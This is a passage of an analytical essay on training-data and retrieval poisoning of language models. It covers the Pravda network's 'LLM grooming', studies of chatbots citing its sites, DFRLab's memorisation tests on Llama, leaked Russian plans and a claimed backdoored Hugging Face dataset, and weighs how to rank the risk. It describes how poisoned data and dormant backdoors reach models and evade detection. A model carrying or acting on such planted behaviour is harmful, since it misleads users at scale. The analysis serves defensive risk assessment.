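VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, the network published more than 3.6 million articles that year. Axios reports in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and publish no original content.

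The sites are so awkward to use that the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suspected people were not the intended audience. The group coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing false stories to influence chatbots. Its researchers were fairly cautious about the motive, writing of the network's "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

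In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Many readers took this as proof of poisoned training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) says "training data" in its headline, but the passage it quotes from NewsGuard is about chatbots' "retrieved data". The difference matters because blocking the sites stops a chatbot from retrieving them but doesn't undo any training.

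Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. On 22 April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims. They asked each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, usually while describing the claim as unverified or disputed. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, withholding the full set, and counting answers that flagged a claim as false along with answers that repeated it.

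Alyukov and colleagues also noticed that the links appeared in answers to very specific questions. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard and produced 14 of the links. Five others, which the researchers had matched closely to Pravda stories, produced the other 20. The remaining three, about broad claims that reputable media had already debunked, produced none. The researchers conclude that the cause is "data voids" (topics on which a search finds little reliable material), not grooming.

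This is good evidence that ordinary users were unlikely to see Pravda material at that time, but weaker evidence that models had learned nothing from it. The chatbots could search the web, so a link mostly shows what a search found. A model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without a link. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. The other 17 might have come from other websites, from training or from the model's own invention, and the study's results don't distinguish between these. Asking the same questions with web search off would have tested the effect of training better.

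Data voids and grooming are also compatible explanations, since a void explains where false material has most influence, while grooming explains why somebody published it. In the Quillnet example, the attacker chose an obscure library because few genuine pages covered it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes earlier research indicating that hostile states may have been targeting such voids. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network does this, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media have covered the subject. Their argument about the network's strategy is fair, but its pages could still fill voids by accident.

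Later counts of chatbot answers also don't distinguish what a model learned in training from what it looked up. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the network in two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate multiplies survey results, search trends and other rough figures, so it could be far off.

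### Evidence from the training text itself

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined the training side more directly by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers take training text. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

That is 160 times the number of poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment, but the comparison is misleading because the Pravda pages cover many different stories and, like the false medical claims, compete with accurate text. Developers also filter Common Crawl before training, so a page in the archive may never end up in a model's training data.

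To find out whether propaganda had reached one, DFRLab used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, which continues a text instead of answering questions. The researchers gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. They couldn't test Pravda this way because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. Instead they tried older propaganda:

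- **RT:** Common Crawl had captured a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, at least 17 times. The model reproduced it almost word for word.
- **Doppelgänger:** Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a site in this Russian influence campaign. The model reproduced none of the content that the researchers tried.
- **Glassbridge:** The articles on this group of pro-China sites load only when a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's program doesn't run scripts, so it had saved empty pages. The model did reproduce a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster that the group had also circulated, in a format the crawler could read.

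The RT result shows convincingly that propaganda can get through a large developer's filters and into a model's weights. It is not clearly a case of poisoning, because RT published the article in January 2023, presumably for people to read, and there is no sign that it meant to change a language model. Completing an article from its first sentence is also different from asserting its claims when a user asks about Ukraine.

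DFRLab infers from the Doppelgänger result that a page in Common Crawl won't necessarily end up in a model's training data. The conclusion is correct in general, but this test doesn't establish it, because models mostly memorise text that is repeated many times in their training data. Meta might have trained on thousands of different Doppelgänger pages without the model being able to reproduce any of them.

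There is better evidence that somebody intends to poison training data. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under US, UK and EU sanctions. The plans include reference websites built to be scraped into AI training datasets, and more than 200,000 web pages for an operation in Germany, with monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. If the documents are genuine, they make an attempt much more likely. But an organisation that wants funding has reasons to exaggerate in its plans, and a quota doesn't show that any model changed.

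At least one developer has acted on the threat. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the model's training data. Once someone has listed the sites, searching for them can take little computing time. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 Pravda domains using 1,482 hours of processor time, which a large cluster could finish in an afternoon. A list works only against sites already identified, so it would not have removed the Quillnet page.

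### What remains

Sorting the cases by what somebody changed leaves very few that could be training-data poisoning of a language model.

| Case | What somebody changed | Kind of attack | Did a language model learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | A program in a model repository | Malware | No; the attack involved no training |
| Hugging Face break-in | Dataset files that ran code | Code execution | No; the attack involved no training |
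| Gmail | Incoming email | Training-data poisoning | No; it targeted a spam filter |
| RT article | Nothing; RT published it as news | Propaganda, with no sign of intent to poison | Yes |
| Pravda network | Web pages | Retrieval poisoning, and possibly attempted training-data poisoning | Unknown |

Tay could be added to the list, although how it learned is uncertain. The only other candidate is the Pravda network, and the evidence for it covers two of the four factors in the product given at the start. There are signs of an attempt, and the network's pages have reached a collection that developers use. There is no evidence that they have affected a model through training.

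None of these cases involves instruction examples, preference comparisons or human ratings for a language model. The closest report is an anonymous and unverified post, *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*. Its writer claims to have put a backdoor into a public dataset that stayed up for six months and was downloaded 2,400 times, apparently in some cases for fine-tuning. The writer doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on it. If the story is true, it shows that a stranger can publish poisoned fine-tuning data, but it isn't evidence that criminals do so.

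### Why would a successful attack leave no record?

A poisoned model can appear in a public record only after somebody notices that it behaves oddly. That may never happen if the behaviour depends on a trigger or looks like an ordinary mistake. The clinic's programmer in the Quillnet example would have no reason to suspect an attacker, because coding assistants often write insecure code anyway.

Someone then has to trace the behaviour to the training data. A model's weights don't record which documents produced a behaviour, and the developer may be the only one with the data to search.

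There is also no obvious place to report poisoning. A software flaw gets an identifier, such as a CVE number, that people can use to look up the affected versions. Poisoned models and datasets have no widely used equivalent. Even if a poisoned dataset had an identifier, users of models trained on it might not know that it applied to them. A developer may have filtered the dataset, mixed it with others and trained several models on the result, and customers may have fine-tuned those models again.

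Finally, a poisoning case enters the records only if somebody publishes it. A developer who finds poison before release can remove it and tell nobody, because no general rule requires an announcement. New EU duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents in digital products began on 11 September 2026. Constantin describes them as "aimed elsewhere" than the risks of AI agents, and they seem to fit poisoned web text no better, because such text exploits no flaw in a product. The anonymous poster claims that Hugging Face removed the dataset within 48 hours but had no means of warning the people who had downloaded it.

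These losses multiply. Suppose that somebody notices 20% of successful poisonings, traces a quarter of those to the data, and publishes half of the traced cases. (These figures are invented.) The share that reaches the public is

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.025.

Forty successful attacks would then produce one public case on average, and the chance of their producing none would be (1 − 0.025)⁴⁰ ≈ 36%. Malware in a model file is much easier to recognise, because a scanner can find the malicious code and an analyst can run it to see what it does. If the corresponding figures for malware were 90%, 90% and 80%, forty attacks would produce about 26 public cases. A database could therefore hold about 26 times as many cases of malware as of poisoned training data even if both attacks succeeded equally often.

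## Should a risk with few recorded incidents be ranked high?

A risk with few recorded incidents can deserve a high rank if it would do great harm and incidents would probably go unrecorded. Training-data poisoning plausibly meets both conditions for companies that train language models on outside data. The case for ranking it high is much weaker for a company that only uses someone else's model, because the company has little control over the training data and attackers have easier ways to harm it.

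### The case for a high rank

A developer usually serves the same weights to every user, so a single successful poisoning can reach all of them. Hershkovitz contrasts this with propaganda, which works only on people who see it. Users of a poisoned model may never see the planted material, only its effect on a summary or recommendation. The effect also lasts until somebody replaces or repairs the model, whereas a prompt injection typically ends with the session. An attacker could plant a backdoor well before a crisis and leave it dormant until then.

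Supporters of a high rank also argue that poisoning is hard to find. Hershkovitz writes that valid-looking poisoned records are hard for screening tools to detect, and that audits of finished models are expensive and may miss small distortions. Souly and colleagues point out that typical evaluations can also miss a backdoor.

Poisoning is also difficult to remove. Hershkovitz describes pruning (cutting out parts of a network) and unlearning (training a model to lose something it has learned) as immature and costly. He therefore wants government agencies to require checks on the origin and integrity of data when people create datasets and models, not only at deployment.

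Poisoning doesn't have to be common to rank high. In an invented example, a company expects 200 successful prompt injections a year, each costing one customer $500, for an expected annual loss of $100,000. A poisoned model that cost each of 20,000 customers $500 would do $10 million of damage, so a 1% annual chance of that would carry the same expected loss. Incident records are far too patchy to rule out a 1% chance.

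The weak point in this argument is that an attack affecting many people is usually hard to hide. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase is hard to find because hardly anyone types the phrase, but for the same reason it would harm few of the 20,000 customers. If most of them were harmed, some would complain. Poisoning can be both harmful and hard to notice if its effects look like ordinary mistakes, as false medical advice or the unsafe Quillnet code would. It can also do great damage through a single victim, which is why a trigger specific to one company's computers is worrying. These cases best support a high rank, but they are only some of the things an attacker could do with a poisoned model.

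### The case against

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) define exposure to an attack as its probability times its cost. They rate the cost of poisoning as large but its probability as close to zero, whether the attacker knows everything about the model or almost nothing, so they put the exposure at about zero. They argue that anyone who could alter a lot of training data would probably do better to put the effort into something else. Similarly, they argue that an attacker who wanted to change a diagnosis could more easily change the patient's record than doctor a medical scan.

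They say the probability is their own judgement. They looked for real cases and found none in which an outsider with limited knowledge had poisoned a model, but they took most of their cases from MITRE ATLAS and left out those that relied only on human effort, which excluded Tay. A tiny probability can also still matter when the loss is large. At one chance in a thousand, the $10 million loss in the example above would still be an expected loss of $10,000 a year.

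Raff and colleagues mainly oppose one expensive remedy, which is to build a "robust" model that attackers can't easily fool. Robust models are usually less accurate. If A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of its predictions that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and if every error costs the same, the robust model is worthwhile only when

pA > z.

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a company could accept losing at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, and less once it counts the cost of the extra training. This calculation fits attacks on single inputs better than poisoning, where one attack can affect thousands of later answers.

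For poisoning, they recommend cheaper measures. A company can digitally sign each training record together with its label, and restore an older version of the data if something goes wrong. They accept that signatures won't stop an attacker who gets hired as a labeller, though having several people label each record would help. Hershkovitz would probably agree with most of this. The two sides disagree greatly about how likely poisoning is, but both would start by tracking where data came from and who changed it.

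For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI models in industry. Of these, 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and only 6.6% said that the data was public. But 39.5% said that outsiders could query their model, so outsiders have more opportunities to attack a running model than to tamper with its training data.

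Research on poisoning has often assumed that attackers have extensive access to the training data. In a review that Grosse and colleagues used, 13 of 16 poisoning papers had the attacker alter 10–30% of the data. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) calls poisoning one of the main threats to trustworthy AI but says some of the threat models are impractical. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) argues that attacks on a small fraction of the data are more realistic.

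That objection is now much weaker for pretraining, since the attack by Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents. It still applies to a company's private fine-tuning data, because an attacker who needs only a few records must still get them into the dataset. However, more than 40% of the practitioners whose training data outsiders couldn't access took at least some of it from public sources, where somebody could have tampered with it first.

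Security teams have limited time and money. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) reports little demand from practitioners for defences against attacks on machine learning, because other attacks are more common. Dave Hayes, a vice president at the software company FusionAuth, told ReversingLabs that he would spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach. He said a breach would be minor if a fooled agent could reach only one record instead of the whole database.

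Prompt injection also remains quicker than poisoning for many attackers. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told the same outlet that every defence against it lowers the chance of success "without reaching zero". If models became much better at resisting injection, poisoning would become relatively more attractive. OWASP's Steve Wilson doesn't think that is happening yet, because he sees attackers improving faster than the models.

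### What can an empty record rule out?

The gap between attacks and public records comes down to two factors, detection and reporting:

recorded incidents = attacks × P(detection) × P(report | detection).

Two recorded incidents could mean four attacks if half of all attacks reach the record, or 400 if only one in 200 does.

A deliberate search is more informative. Suppose that a share q of all models is poisoned, and that investigators check n models chosen independently, using a test that always works. The chance that they find nothing is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing, known as the 95% upper bound:

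q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the test catches only a share d of the poisoned models, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − dq)ⁿ, and the bound becomes roughly

q ≈ 3/(nd).

For an invented search of 300 models that finds no poisoning, the bounds are:

| Share of poisoned models the test would catch | Upper bound on the poisoning rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | No useful bound |

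With a test that catches one case in ten, investigators would have to check 3,000 models to get the bound down to 1%.

The models must also be independent. If all 300 were fine-tuned from the same five base models, the search would amount to only five independent checks for poison in the pretraining data. Even with a perfect test, the bound would then be 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. The value of d is also uncertain, because researchers can estimate it by planting backdoors and counting how many a test finds, but a real attacker may hide a backdoor better.

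An incident database doesn't provide n, because nobody knows how many models people examined without finding anything to report, so the formula can't give a bound based on the few poisoning cases in public records. Carlini and colleagues' search for malicious images on lapsed domains comes closer to providing n, but it covered only one route into two image datasets and ended in 2022.

Poor detection supports a high rank less than it may seem to. Raising the upper bound from 1% to 10% doesn't make 10% likely. If 5% of models were poisoned, a perfect test would almost certainly find at least one case in 300 checks. If only 0.1% were poisoned, it would find nothing about 74% of the time, so finding nothing would be overwhelming evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. With a test that catches one case in a hundred, the chance of finding nothing is about 86% at the higher rate and 99.7%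 at the lower, so finding nothing would barely change analysts' beliefs. To justify a high rank, they would need other evidence that attackers are interested in poisoning models and able to do it.

### Does the "defense effect" apply to poisoning?

Invicti and Infosecurity Magazine both report OWASP's argument that defenders' hard work keeps the number of recorded incidents low, but only for prompt injection. Using the argument to rank poisoning high would require independent evidence that defences explain its low count, rather than poor detection or a lack of attempts.

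Existing barriers may partly explain why few poisoning incidents have been recorded. Most of the companies in the survey by Grosse and colleagues kept outsiders away from their training data, and ordinary quality filters removed most of the planted comments in the simulation by Graf and colleagues. But developers use such filters mainly to remove bad text, and companies have other reasons to keep data private, so these barriers don't show that anyone has been stopping actual poisoning attempts. Defences designed specifically against poisoning have a poor record, according to NIST's taxonomy.

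Blocked poisoning attempts are also harder to count than blocked prompt injections. A company that screens prompts can log each attempt to override its instructions, but when a filter drops a web page as spam, the developer can't tell from that alone whether the page's author was trying to poison a model. Researchers could test whether defences explain the low count by comparing developers with strong and weak defences, after searching equally hard for poison in both groups. If defences do explain it, the weakly defended group should have clearly more cases.

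There is much better evidence that poisoning is hard to detect. In several experiments, ordinary tests failed to distinguish models that researchers had deliberately poisoned from clean ones. An attack could therefore stay hidden, although the experiments don't show that any has. There is also some evidence that attempts are rare. Carlini and colleagues found no malicious use of the domains they checked, and prompt injection is often easier than poisoning. Leaked plans from Russia's Social Design Agency suggest that propagandists are an exception.

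Poor detection and few attempts probably explain most of the low incident count, and the defense effect OWASP describes explains little of it. The cause affects how companies should spend their security budgets. If strong defenses were holding attackers back, a developer who cut them could expect more successful attacks. If the main problem is detection, extra money would be better spent looking for poison in existing datasets and models. If hardly anyone is trying, cheap precautions may be enough for most companies.

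### Is the agreement among the documents independent?

Standards bodies and agencies in several countries warn about poisoning, but they rely on much of the same material, so their warnings are not fully independent evidence of the risk.

| Evidence | Documents that use it |
|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues' study of web-scale datasets | OWASP's 2025 entry, NIST's taxonomy, MITRE ATLAS and NSA's joint guidance |
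| Microsoft's Tay chatbot | OWASP's 2025 entry, NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS |
| VirusTotal | NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS |
| PoisonGPT | OWASP's 2025 entry and MITRE ATLAS |

How much this matters can be put roughly in numbers. If m sources give equally reliable estimates, and each pair of estimates has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Five documents with a correlation of 0.8 would count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2. The correlation here is invented, and nobody has measured the real one, but documents that cite the same study for the same point must have a high one.

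The documents also cite one another. The national agencies cite NIST and OWASP, and OWASP expanded its mappings to NIST and MITRE ATLAS in its latest edition. These mappings help security teams find the same attack in another catalogue, but they don't mean that NIST or MITRE agrees with OWASP's rank.

OWASP's list may influence the people who vote on it. OWASP says people downloaded the 2026 edition more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours. Many of the next edition's voters will presumably have read it, and some may fear poisoning partly because it has been in the top five since 2023. If so, a steady rank over several editions is weaker evidence than the same number of independent polls would be.

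Shared sources are less of a problem for the claim that poisoning can work. Souly, Hu, Graf, Sanderson and their respective colleagues all trained their own models, as did the medical team at NYU Langone, so their results are reasonably independent evidence. Most of the documents above don't cite these results, however, and several came out too early to do so. Agreement among the documents adds very little evidence about how often attackers try poisoning, because most of them don't estimate it and those that describe real cases mostly rely on the same few.

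### Who should use which ranking?

Organisations differ in how much an attacker could affect them through training data, and even more in what they can do about it.

| Type of organisation | Training data that could affect it | What it can control | Sensible priority for poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a model through an interface | The supplier's | Choice of supplier, permissions, checks on answers | Low |
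| Fine-tunes somebody else's model | The supplier's and its own | The above, plus its own examples and who can edit them | Medium; higher if outsiders supply examples |
| Trains a model from scratch | Its own, including any web text | The whole training process | High |
| Keeps training on users' messages or ratings | The above, plus whatever users send | Which messages and ratings enter training | High |

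The priorities in the last column are judgements, and a company whose model controls something dangerous should move up a level.

A company in the first group can influence only the last step between a poisoning attempt and harm, which is whether somebody acts on a bad answer. It can ask its supplier about data checks but can't carry them out itself. Its time is better spent preventing prompt injection and limiting its model's permissions. It should also guard against retrieval poisoning in any document store the model searches.

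The second group is large. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% said they fine-tuned third-party models. The researchers pointed out that an attacker who tampers with the original model doesn't need access to the company's own data. The survey did not include people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure the size of the first group.

OWASP's list is for people who build applications around a model, which could include all four groups, and a single rank can't suit them all. Fifth place is probably too high for a company that only calls a model and too low for one that trains on crawled text. The second company would get more from NIST's taxonomy, which separates the kinds of poisoning by what the attacker controls, and from ATLAS's case studies, which it could adapt into tests of its own data pipeline. It would still have to estimate for itself how likely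 poisoning is. Hershkovitz addresses national governments and the agencies that run critical systems, which have more reason than a typical firm to worry about an attacker willing to wait years.

Developers and regulators also have a reason to rank poisoning higher than any single customer would. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 companies use the same model, that a poisoned version would cost each of them $50,000, and that the annual chance of this is 0.1%. Each company's expected loss is only $50 a year, too little to justify much effort. Across all the companies it is $500,000 a year, and because they share a model, the losses would all occur together. Only the developer can prevent them at the source, and it may do too little if its customers would bear most of the cost.

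A company can't choose among these priorities until it knows which models it has. Mend.io, which sells tools for finding them, says that very few enterprises have a reliable inventory of the AI components that can take actions on their systems. The claim helps Mend.io sell those tools, but the problem is plausible. For example, a company might think it only uses somebody else's model while one of its departments fine-tunes a support chatbot on customer messages.
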